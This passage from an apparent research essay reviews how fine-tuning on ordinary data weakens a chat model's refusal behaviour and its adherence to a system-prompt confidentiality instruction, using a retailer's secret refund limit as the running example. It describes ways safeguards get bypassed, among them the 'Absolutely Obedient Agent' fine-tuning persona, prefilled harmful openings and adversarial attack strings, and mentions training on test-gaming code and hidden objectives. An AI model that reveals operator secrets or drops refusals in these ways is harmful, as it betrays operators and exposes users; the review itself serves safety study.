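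*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) did compare models before and after training on general-purpose data. In its privacy test, a user gave the model a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. Leakage rose by 12% on average after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the replies that people preferred. Little of the rise came from the earlier supervised fine-tuning, which is the kind of training the retailer would use. The training also started from four raw pretrained models rather than from finished assistants. And the user who asked for the information had supplied it, so repeating it would hardly have been a breach of confidence.

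*DecodingTrust* (2023) includes a setup that these tests lack, in which a system prompt tells the model to protect personal data, the chat history contains the data, and a user asks for it. GPT-3.5 disclosed email addresses and secret keys even when the prompt included examples of refusals. The benchmark tested existing models without fine-tuning them further. Moving the secret into the system prompt and adding a fine-tuning step would provide most of the missing experiment.

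Such an experiment would need leak rates with and without the confidentiality instruction, for both the original and the tuned model. Let ℓ(*m*, order) be the leak rate of model *m* when its system prompt contains the instruction, and ℓ(*m*, no order) the rate when that sentence is missing. The protection that the instruction gives is

E(*m*) = ℓ(*m*, no order) − ℓ(*m*, order),

and the damage from fine-tuning is E(original) − E(tuned). Suppose the original model leaks in 60% of conversations without the instruction and 2% with it, and the tuned model in 70% and 40%. The instruction's protection has fallen from 58 points to 30, so the damage is 28 points. The simpler comparison of 2% with 40% gives 38 points, but 10 of those reflect a model that has become more talkative in general.

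The secret refund limit should be a new random figure in each conversation, so that the model could not produce it from memory or by a lucky guess. The researchers would also need to check that the assistant still applies the limit, by approving refunds below it and passing larger ones to a supervisor. Otherwise, a model that no longer used its system prompt would appear to be keeping the secret. They would need several training sets, including a deliberately cautious one, because even cautious examples reduced some models' accuracy in the privacy tests by Goel and colleagues. An open-weight model and LoRA would be enough for these experiments.

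### Prohibitions in the system prompt

For offensive language, the measurements needed to calculate E already exist. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions further trained to reason step by step. Each model was asked to continue about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text. Some system prompts were neutral, some forbade toxic content even if the user requested it, and some demanded it. An automatic scorer rated the final replies. A customer who asks for the refund limit puts the model in a similar position, because the user invites what the system prompt forbids.

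When the system prompt forbade toxicity, the average score was 13.46% for the original models and 40.89% after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The first average covers five models, however, and the second covers only three. The originals of those three averaged 18.7%, so the like-for-like rise is 22 points instead of 27. The scores for each model show more than the averages do:

| Model | Version | Neutral prompt | Toxicity forbidden | Toxicity demanded |
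|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Original | 11.93 | 10.49 | 27.50 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Tuned | 40.35 | 41.26 | 43.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 32.59 | 27.57 | 57.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tuned | 41.15 | 40.54 | 47.20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 27.39 | 17.99 | 57.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Tuned | 44.28 | 40.88 | 57.04 |

In the original models, forbidding toxicity lowered the score by 1.4, 5.0 and 9.4 points, from smallest to largest. In the tuned models, it lowered two scores by 0.6 and 3.4 points and raised the third by 0.9. The protection E therefore fell from an average of 5.3 points to 1.0. The gap between demanding toxicity and forbidding it also shrank, from 17 points to 2 in the smallest model, from 30 to 7 in the middle one and from 40 to 16 in the largest. The system prompt had less effect on the tuned models in both directions, so they had not simply become ruder. The retailer is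 worried about this weaker effect.

The comparison is limited evidence about support chats. Training on long chains of reasoning changed these models in many ways. They declined to answer 83% of simple moral questions, while the original models declined 0.5%. Their weaker obedience may therefore be part of a broad change in behavior that milder fine-tuning would not cause. Not all training on reasoning has this effect. Versions of the same three models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model still responded to the prohibition, which lowered their scores by 5.0 to 8.9 points.

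Kini and colleagues also tested personal data. The user listed details such as the email addresses of five people and then asked for one of them. Without examples to follow, the original models disclosed it in 86.30% of cases. Adding three examples of refusals to the prompt cut that to 22.36%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same examples cut the rate only from 96.65% to 82.72%. Models trained to imitate a stronger model leaked in 5.12% of cases when given the examples. The system prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant", so the models that leaked were failing to follow the examples rather than an operator's instruction.

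Training on narrower tasks has had less consistent effects. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on mathematics or programming and ran a similar test with refusal examples. Leaks of personal data from earlier in the conversation went up for some models and down for others. But the 7B chat model became less likely to decline requests for email addresses that it might have memorised before fine-tuning. It declined 77% of the time before fine-tuning, 34% after mathematics training and 59% after programming training. It revealed hardly any real addresses in either case, apparently because it had memorised few. A refund limit in the system prompt is always available to the model, so declining less often could do more harm there.

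### Short answers and broken formats

Companies often fine-tune on brief factual answers. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured how this affects instruction-following. They trained separate copies of three small assistants (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on recent biomedical articles and on technical documents about energy and engineering, with 9,600 question-answer pairs per domain. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions.

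The tuned models kept the short style on other tasks. On IFEval, a benchmark that uses software to check whether replies follow instructions, the median reply shrank from 190 words to 20 and accuracy fell by 45 percentage points on average. In one example, the user asks for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 writes a lowercase letter of 155 words. The tuned version writes "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which is neither a letter nor in lowercase.

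Accuracy fell by 11 points on requirements about length but by 55 points or more on those about structure or particular content, such as a required opening or ending, so brevity alone doesn't explain the failures. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the scoring software could not read 45% of answers, up from 6%, because the models no longer kept to the answer format. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. The researchers scored that test from the probabilities the models assigned to the options, so the models did not have to write anything.

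To prevent the loss, Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions before the fine-tuning. During fine-tuning they then penalised the tuned model for departing from the original's predictions on those saved replies. The training procedure minimises

L = L_D + λ L_R, with λ = 0.25,

where L_D is the usual loss on the new facts and L_R is the average, over every position in the saved replies, of the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the tuned model's. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. This reduced the average decline across five general benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned as many new facts as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA offered a worse bargain. It cut the average decline to 13.7 points, but the models gained only 5.1 points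 on the new facts instead of 15.2.

The choice of text to replay made a large difference. IFEval accuracy still fell by 43 points when the penalty was applied to the new factual answers, by 14 when it was applied to free-running text that the original model had produced outside the chat template, and by about 3 when it was applied to the model's replies to instructions. The penalty directly constrains the model only in the contexts where the trainer applies it. The saved replies covered instruction-following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. To protect discretion this way, the retailer would presumably need to replay conversations in which a system prompt contains a secret and the original model keeps it, though the researchers did not test confidentiality.

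IFEval requirements also differ from a confidentiality instruction because they specify what a reply must contain and come from the user. Still, training on terse replies could plausibly affect whether a model discloses the refund limit. If the original model answers "What's the most you can do?" with three courteous sentences about looking into the complaint, it has room to avoid the figure. For a model trained to answer in a few words, the shortest direct answer is "150 euros". Terse replies also leave less room for facts nobody asked about, so short training answers might increase leaks to customers who ask and reduce unprompted ones.

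### Whether the tuned model still reads its context

To obey an instruction, a model must first find and understand it in its input. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning pretrained models on conversations made them worse at finding and understanding information in user-supplied text when the input was formatted with the chat template. They associate this decline with a role bias, in which the model learns to treat text differently depending on whether the markup labels it as the user's or the assistant's. The bias came from training examples in which the assistant's reply hardly depended on what the user had written.

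Their remedy keeps those examples in the training data. They devised a measure of how much each reply depends on its context and added an indicator to the context-dependent examples during training, so that the model could learn the two kinds of reply separately. In tests of three pretrained models on four tasks that require close reading, this largely prevented the loss without harming general instruction-following.

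Old support chats probably contain many context-independent replies. "I'm sorry to hear that, could you send me your order number?" fits almost any complaint under almost any system prompt. If the bias extends to system prompts, which the study did not test, thousands of such replies would teach the model to give the operator's text little weight. That would not necessarily cause a leak, because the figure of 150 and the order to withhold it are in the same text, and a model that ignored both would have nothing to disclose. A leak occurs only if the model still uses the figure but no longer follows the order. This may happen quite easily, because a customer's question about refunds is directly related to the figure but doesn't mention the order.

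Fine-tuning can make a model's performance depend less on how an instruction is worded. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using the same instruction in all 10,000 training examples. Choi then tested the models on paraphrases of that instruction and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of performance across them. Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity by about 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning alone made no clear difference in the 8-billion-parameter model, although the choice of training instruction did affect the outcome.

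Low sensitivity has two possible explanations, though. The tuned model may understand every wording equally well, or it may have learned the task so thoroughly that it can do it without the instruction. All of Choi's paraphrases called for the same judgement, so both kinds of model would score alike. The retailer needs the first kind, because it may lower the limit next year or add a second confidential figure, and the model must then respond to the change in the system prompt's meaning.

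### The prompt used in training

Developers fine-tuning a chat model can start each training conversation with the system prompt that the assistant will use once deployed, a different one or none. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested how well these options preserve refusal of harmful requests, using models that are now old. They trained the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with or without Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the assistant to be helpful, respectful and safe. Then they tested each tuned model with and without that prompt on 400 direct requests for harmful help. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and only those rated 5 counted as harmful.

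| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Harmful replies (%) | Arithmetic correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 2.75 | 20.32 |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 0.00 | 6.52 |
| None | None | 11.00 | 33.39 |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 18.08 | 33.51 |
| None | Safety prompt | 1.08 | 30.00 |
| Safety prompt | None | 6.83 | 31.59 |

Lyu and colleagues got the best result by leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it for testing, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". Using the prompt in both training and testing gave the worst result. They report the same advantage for their method with Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with training on medical conversations and general instructions.

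The table also shows that adding the safety prompt cut harmful replies from 11.00% to 1.08% in the model trained without it, but raised them from 6.83% to 18.08% in the model trained with it. After six passes through arithmetic problems, the second model had apparently learned to treat the safety text as a cue to answer whatever came next. The researchers saw the same pattern with two other protective prompts. One, which adds safety reminders before and after the user's message, led to 21.50% harmful replies when used during both training and testing, but 0.17% when added only after training.

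Using different prompts in training and testing helps only if the prompt added for testing is a safety prompt. When the researchers trained without a safety prompt and tested with Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction format, the rate of harmful replies rose to 20.50%. Even a safety prompt gave only partial protection against machine-generated attack strings. These succeeded 15% of the time against the model that received the safety prompt only in testing, compared with 2% against the original model with the same prompt and 37% against the model that never had it.

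Fine-tuning can weaken refusal in newer models too. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports weakened refusal in 22 of 40 LoRA fine-tuning runs across eight models. It is unknown whether the choice of training prompt matters as much in those models.

OpenAI's fine-tuning guidance recommends nearly the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues do. It advises developers to include the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning in every training example, especially if they have few examples. This is meant to produce the best performance on the developer's own task, for which training conditions should match those in service. Lyu and colleagues want to preserve behavior that the model already had and that the training data do not cover. Using different prompts in training and in service helps with this because what the model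 learns stays partly tied to the training prompt. In their arithmetic experiment, this mismatch prevented most of the harmful replies, but accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than with the safety prompt used throughout.

Inoculation prompting, described in 2025, deliberately uses the same link between a trained behaviour and the prompt it was trained with. Tan and colleagues, and separately Wichers and colleagues, trained models on examples of an unwanted behaviour under a prompt that explicitly asked for it. The models then showed less of the behaviour when the prompt was absent. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training prompt said that the assistant always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the tuned model still wrote in capitals, but in English. Wichers and colleagues used the method on programming examples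 that cheat by passing only the tests supplied, with a training prompt that requested that kind of code.

This may work because of how the training loss is calculated. A reply adds −log *p* to the loss, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives it. If the prompt requests the behaviour, *p* may be 0.9, which adds about 0.1. If nothing in the prompt calls for it, *p* may be 0.01, which adds about 4.6. Training then changes the weights much more to make the reply likely, and the change can spread to other prompts. The trigger word in Goel and colleagues' experiments is a dangerous case of the same link between a behaviour and something in the prompt.

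### Choosing a training prompt for the refund assistant

None of these experiments involved a secret, so applying them to the retailer requires inference. Suppose the retailer follows OpenAI's advice and places its full system prompt before every old chat. Most of the chats are about parcels and sizes, so the instruction "Do not reveal this limit" makes no difference to them. Judging by the arithmetic experiment, the model could learn to treat the prompt as a cue for the staff's chatty manner and stop following it as an instruction. Chats in which an employee names the limit would be worse, because each would be an example of disobeying the instruction directly above it. The original model assigns such a reply a low probability under that instruction, so the loss would be high and the resulting change in the weights large.

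If the retailer trains without a system prompt and adds one only when the assistant is in use, the model can't learn from the chats to ignore the prompt's instruction, because they don't contain it. This seems safer, though Lyu and colleagues' experiment is an imperfect analogy. Llama 2 Chat had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and the safety prompt only reinforced that tendency. The retailer's model has no such tendency to enforce a refund limit, so it must obey an unfamiliar instruction after training on thousands of examples without a system prompt. The fall from 11.00% to 1.08% shows that a system prompt can still have a strong effect after this kind of training, at least when it asks for something the model already tends to do.

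Inoculation would suit a retailer whose old chats contain disclosures that it can't easily remove. The retailer could train the model on those chats under a prompt saying that staff may discuss refund limits freely, then replace that sentence with the confidentiality instruction when it deploys the model. The tuned model might then associate disclosing limits with that permission. But the method requires someone to identify and describe the unwanted behaviour. It would do little if the model became less discreet after training on chats that contain no disclosures, and it would not stop the model from memorising the limits.

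These choices are all meant to limit damage. Unlike training aimed at the instruction hierarchy, they don't add examples of the assistant declining to reveal information.

The retailer could also compromise by leaving the two sentences about the refund limit out of the system prompt during training and restoring them when it deploys the model. The model would learn the staff's manner with nearly the same prompt it will have in use, which should preserve most of the benefit OpenAI has in mind, and no training example would show anyone ignoring the confidentiality instruction. However, the experiments on training prompts changed the entire prompt, and the model may still carry over its new habits when only two sentences of a long prompt are different.

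## Why fine-tuning weakens a confidentiality instruction

Fine-tuning on old support chats adjusts the model's weights to make the staff's replies more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the loss for such training with the system prompt as a separate term. For *m* examples, each with a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and a reply *a*, the procedure minimises

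L = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ), summed over i = 1 to m.

The system prompt lowers this loss only if it helps to predict the reply. The most that any model could gain from reading it, on average per example, is

I(A; S | U) = H(A | U) − H(A | S, U),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the reply, given the user's message alone in the first term and the system prompt as well in the second. The gain is zero if the examples have no system prompt, if they all have the same one, or if the prompts differ in ways that make no difference to the replies. The retailer's chats would almost certainly meet one of these conditions. A model that ignored the operator's text could then fit the chats as well as one that obeyed it.

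Fine-tuning can weaken the model's tendency to obey a confidentiality instruction even if nothing in the data discourages obeying it. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that makes the model chattier can also alter how it treats instructions. Some training chats may also directly discourage caution. Suppose an employee in one chat writes "I'll put 40 euros back on your card", while the original model, given the confidentiality instruction, tends to avoid naming any amount. Training on that chat then makes the model more likely to name an amount.

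The size of the gain also doesn't determine how much damage to expect. In the arithmetic experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the gain was zero both when every training example had the same safety prompt and when none had one. But when both models were tested with that prompt, the one trained with it gave far more harmful replies.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked a similar effect during training by measuring how far models rely on facts in their input when those facts contradict what the models learned earlier. Reliance rose at first and then fell, even while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Early on, examples that can't be answered without the supplied text have a high loss and draw the model's attention to that text. Once the model has learned those, it can reduce the loss further on examples where the text repeats what it already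 knows, and its attention shifts away from the text. Reliance fell even when the researchers trained only on examples that came with a supplied text. They studied facts, not an operator's instructions, but the stock replies in old support chats are probably also examples where the supplied text repeats what the model already knows.

### A toy model of disclosure

An invented calculation shows how modest changes could turn a rare leak into a common one. Let *h* be the pull towards a helpful, direct answer and *c* the constraint from the confidentiality instruction. Suppose that the log-odds of disclosing the refund limit are *h* − *c*, so that the chance of disclosure is

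p = 1 / (1 + e^−(h − c)).

The original model has *h* = 2 and *c* = 6, and the tuned model has *h* = 4 and *c* = 5. The two middle rows show what would happen if fine-tuning changed only one of these numbers.

| Pull *h* | Constraint *c* | Chance of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 6 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 26.9% |

In the second row, the leak rate is more than six times higher even though the instruction is as strong as before. Together, the two changes add 25 percentage points to the leak rate, almost twice the sum of their separate effects.

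The numbers in this example are arbitrary, but researchers could estimate real ones by measuring how often a model leaks the secret with and without the instruction. Without the instruction, *c* is zero, so the log-odds of a leak equal *h*. The drop in log-odds when the instruction is added equals *c*. For example, a model that leaks in 60% of conversations without the instruction and 2% with it has a pull of 0.4 and a constraint of 4.3. If the rates after fine-tuning are 70% and 40%, the pull is 0.8 and the constraint is 1.3, so fine-tuning has mostly weakened the constraint. This method assumes that the two influences add up on the log-odds scale, which nobody has checked for secrets.

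### Four explanations

Qi, Zeng and colleagues were also the first to show that harmless data can weaken a safeguard. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of requests that drew a fully harmful reply rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The increases were slightly smaller with Dolly. Some of the increase may have come from using the same system prompt in training and testing, which Lyu and colleagues later found to be risky.

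They suggested two causes, forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, and tested neither. Later work allows a finer division. For the refund assistant, the candidates are:

| Explanation | What fine-tuning has changed | What the retailer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| General forgetting | The model handles language and instructions less well overall | It also breaks other rules in its prompt and makes more mistakes |
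| New opening words | Replies begin with an answer where they used to begin by declining | It leaks mainly when a customer asks directly |
| Permission to use all context | The model treats anything in its input as fit to mention | It also volunteers other details from the prompt |
| New character | The model writes as the sort of employee who appears in the chats | Its tone and attitudes change in unrelated conversations |

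Several of these could operate at once.

### Whether the model has forgotten

A general loss of ability would lower scores on most tests, but in the experiments by Goel and colleagues, models that failed on privacy kept stable results for general knowledge and for refusing malicious tasks. The trigger experiment also counts against this explanation, because the same model, with the same weights, protected confidential information without the trigger word and leaked it with the trigger word. However, that model's training included cautious replies, which may have preserved its ability to protect confidential information.

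The most thorough test so far concerns harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao et al., November 2026) examines whether models that have stopped refusing can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues used LoRA to train seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on each of five harmless datasets with three random seeds. Each run used 1,600 examples. An eighth model and some runs that changed all the weights brought the total to 138 tuned models.

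Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs on the seven main models, meaning that the model complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. Dolly weakened refusal in 18 runs and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. The median rise in compliance was 22 points for Alpaca, 22 for Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. School arithmetic weakened refusal in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, and medical exam questions in none. The researchers did not test support chats, which resemble open-ended instructions such as Alpaca's more than they resemble the exam questions.

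Results also varied by chance: runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and sometimes as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning weakened refusal with one seed but not with another. A retailer that trains twice on the same chats could therefore find that only one of the two assistants keeps its secret.

The researchers examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token after each layer. They trained a linear classifier, which is a weighted sum with a threshold, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's hidden states, then applied it unchanged to every tuned model. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as before. In all 138 models, a randomly chosen harmful request would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of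 the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its reply. Cao and colleagues measured the separation there as

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation.

The separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured by d′, kept a median of 87% of its original size in models that still refused, but 38% in models with weakened refusal. The requests with which a model complied had moved furthest towards the harmless side. Some of this loss happens with any fine-tuning. A classifier for request length, an irrelevant property, also lost separation at the same point. It kept 72% where refusal held and 58% where it weakened.

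These results are strong evidence against the idea that the models lost their information about harm, at least after light fine-tuning. They don't prove that a tuned model uses the information the classifier finds. The near-perfect scores also depend partly on where the requests came from. With requests from other collections, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

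Repair experiments also suggest that fine-tuned models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 harmless examples, then found that 10 examples of refusing were enough to bring harmful replies back to zero. A model that had lost the underlying distinction would presumably need more. But they checked for side effects with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which wouldn't show whether the models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

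Heavier training does cause forgetting. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to what guessing would get. With LoRA and the same examples, the score fell only to 65.3%, but the share of harmful replies rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. A retailer that uses LoRA could easily end up with an assistant that has lost much of its restraint while showing no sign of general decline.

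A model can also keep its ability to find information in the input but not use it. When Wang and colleagues removed the chat template, chat models regained much of their ability to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. With the template, the models gave less attention to the user's text and more to their own side of the conversation.

### The first words of a reply

According to a theory that gained support in 2024, safety training changes little beyond the opening of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the replies of the pretrained model, which has no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the chat model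 the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

If restraint depends so much on the opening, fine-tuning could remove it by teaching the model to start differently. To test this, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained models while holding back changes to the first five tokens of each reply. Their method multiplies the usual training signal at token *t* by

w = 2σ(β[log p_original − log p_tuned]),

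where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the two probabilities are those of the training token in the original and the tuned model. The weight *w* begins at 1 and shrinks as the tuned model comes to favour that token more than the original did. A larger β makes it shrink sooner, and the researchers set β higher for the first five tokens than for the rest.

Ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. Limiting how much training could change the first tokens of a reply kept the rate to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This is fairly direct evidence that changes to the opening words caused most of the increase in that model. Ordinary training on the same harmless data hardly increased harmful replies from Gemma 1.1 7B, so that model can't be used to test this explanation.

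Guo and colleagues found a more variable effect. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, then began the models' replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This reduced harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had earlier received 10,000 examples of refusing, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received 256. The opening words therefore can't fully explain the second model's harmful replies. How far into a reply safety training has an effect also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

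Privacy training can be shallow in the same way. *Beyond Output Suppression* (2026) examined models that read images and were fine-tuned to withhold sensitive details. Almost all the training methods lost their protective effect when a reply was made to start with the first few tokens the model would have written before that training.

A refund assistant that declines with "I'm afraid I can't discuss that" could lose this opening after training on chats that start with "Of course" or "No problem". Shi and colleagues found that a drift towards very short answers accompanied a loss of accuracy across 60 tuned models, and such a drift would leave even less room for the opening. Support staff also often apologise before offering something. After thousands of replies like "I'm sorry about the delay, I'll refund the postage", an apology may no longer lead the model to decline. But confidentiality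 depends less on the opening than refusal does, because the assistant is supposed to help with the complaint and leave out one figure, which might come up in the third sentence.

### Permission to use whatever is in the context

Goel and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the model learns it may use any information it can access. Their comparison of eager and cautious office assistants supports this. So does the finding that models become less discreet after training on debugging code, where there are no apologies or refusals to displace.

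Another analysis scored each training example by how far it pushed the model away from privacy-preserving replies. The examples that pushed it furthest were conversations in which people described their feelings at length and the assistant responded with sympathy. Detached, businesslike exchanges pushed the model toward privacy-preserving replies, even when they contained personal facts. This fits less well with the idea that the model simply learns that all context is usable. Warmth seems to have a separate effect, since otherwise an exchange that used personal facts efficiently should do as much harm as an emotional one.

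If this account is right, anything in the retailer's system prompt could leak. A model that treats its whole input as material for the reply might mention the refund limit to a customer who asked only about a late parcel. It might also mention the supplier's name or an internal phone number, which the prompt doesn't protect, and such leaks would be a useful warning. The account doesn't explain why a model would disobey an explicit instruction to keep something confidential. The learned habit would have to be strong enough to outweigh that instruction, and the privacy experiments included no such instructions.

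### A change of character

The model may also learn from the chats what kind of person to imitate. Someone who writes warmly, bends rules for upset customers and hates to leave a complaint open might well mention the limit. A model that imitates such a person could mention it too, even if none of the chats it was trained on did.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that a model can learn a new persona from only ten training examples. In these, the assistant called itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carried out harmless requests. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no fully harmful replies, even with the persona in its system prompt. After ten passes through the examples, it gave fully harmful replies to 87.3% of harmful requests. However, the examples also taught the model to open every reply with the same agreeable words, so the experiment supports the explanation about first words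 at least as well as the one about personas.

Other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats this as damage to the model's character. The training software for Qwen2.5 32B normally inserts a system prompt telling the model that it is Qwen. When the researchers removed that prompt during training, misbehaviour decreased for all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. They take this to mean that the model must have a character for the damage to occur. A simpler explanation may be that removing the prompt changes what the model can associate the new behaviour with, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

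*Spilling the Beans* (2025) compares a broad character with a narrow instruction more cleanly. The researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes and then tested whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. The honesty spread further when the training prompt described an uncompromisingly honest persona, and less when it only told the model to admit mistakes. The second result fits the inoculation effect reported in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). If the same is true of discretion, a training prompt such as "You are Anna, who will do anything for a customer" would be riskier than "Write in short, friendly sentences", even if the training chats were identical. None of these studies measured leaks from a system prompt.

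### What happens in the last layers

Goel and colleagues also looked for the privacy failure inside one of their models, Llama 3 8B, after training it on the eager office-assistant replies. They used the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into scores for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

z_ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ).

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The result is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at layer ℓ.

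The researchers averaged the difference between the probabilities of the private and the leaky answer over 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. In the original model, the difference stayed near zero through the early layers and clearly favoured the private answer close to the output. In the tuned model, it stayed near zero for most of the network and ended up favouring the leaky answer.

Their other measurement used steering vectors, which researchers can add to hidden states to push a model towards one kind of reply. For each layer they subtracted the average hidden state for leaky replies from the average for private ones, which gives a direction *v*. They then compared the original and tuned models by cosine similarity:

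cos(v_original, v_tuned) = (v_original · v_tuned) / (|v_original| |v_tuned|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A direction for commonsense questions stayed nearly the same throughout. The privacy direction drifted in layers 25 to 30, and its similarity reached −0.75 in the last layer, so it had largely reversed.

Goel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrites privacy norms selectively. Their evidence is limited to a single model with 8 billion parameters, 50 scenarios and training data designed to include overstepping. The reversed direction could also partly represent the general switch from no to yes that PrivacyLens can't rule out. The logit lens detects only what already resembles an output token, so it can't show that earlier layers no longer contain the distinction.

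A single direction may be a poor summary of privacy. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable sharing in ConfAIde, the benchmark that Shetty and colleagues used. One direction did no better than guessing. Three directions ranked a random acceptable case above an unacceptable one 77% of the time, and a trained classifier reached 84%. A large change in one direction could therefore leave much of the model's information about privacy intact.

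Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to harmful requests and found that the signal for refusing remained after fine-tuning. The scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher. In the toy example, this corresponds to *c* still being present but *h* now exceeding it.

They also copied the original model's hidden state at the start of the reply into the tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, which they read as proof that the last layer causes the failure. But the model computes its first output token directly from that state, so copying it will restore most of the original preference wherever the fault arose. Cao and colleagues found that changes had already appeared by the middle layers in five of their eight models.

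### Whether the model still registers the instruction

The work on harmful requests suggests that a fine-tuned model can still distinguish the requests it should refuse but no longer refuses them. Something similar is true of privacy even without fine-tuning. Wang, Xiong and Shu found that the hidden states of four ordinary chat models distinguished proper from improper sharing almost perfectly on their own test cases. Yet in role-play, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. Sharing was improper in only half of the scenarios, so the rate in that half may have been nearly twice as high. Leaks fell to 5% when the researchers adjusted the hidden states along three directions at once, for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. Adjusting only one of the three increased leaks.

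A model may therefore also recognise a secret and still reveal it, and fine-tuning might make this more likely. But no general norm makes a figure like 150 euros confidential, so the model has to work out that it is secret in each conversation by connecting the customer's question, the figure and the order not to reveal it. Fine-tuning could break this connection without affecting the model's general sense of privacy.

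No published study seems to have tested whether a tuned model connects the confidentiality instruction with the customer's question. Researchers could use the method of Cao and colleagues, with one precaution. Because the instruction is in the input, its wording will almost certainly leave some trace in the hidden states, whether or not the model makes the connection. To avoid detecting only that trace, they could write system prompts with two figures, such as a refund limit and a delivery time, and vary which one the instruction protects. They would then train a classifier on the original model's hidden states to detect whether the customer is asking about the protected figure. They could apply this classifier to the tuned model, and to a copy of the original whose weights they had changed at random by the same amount as tuning did.

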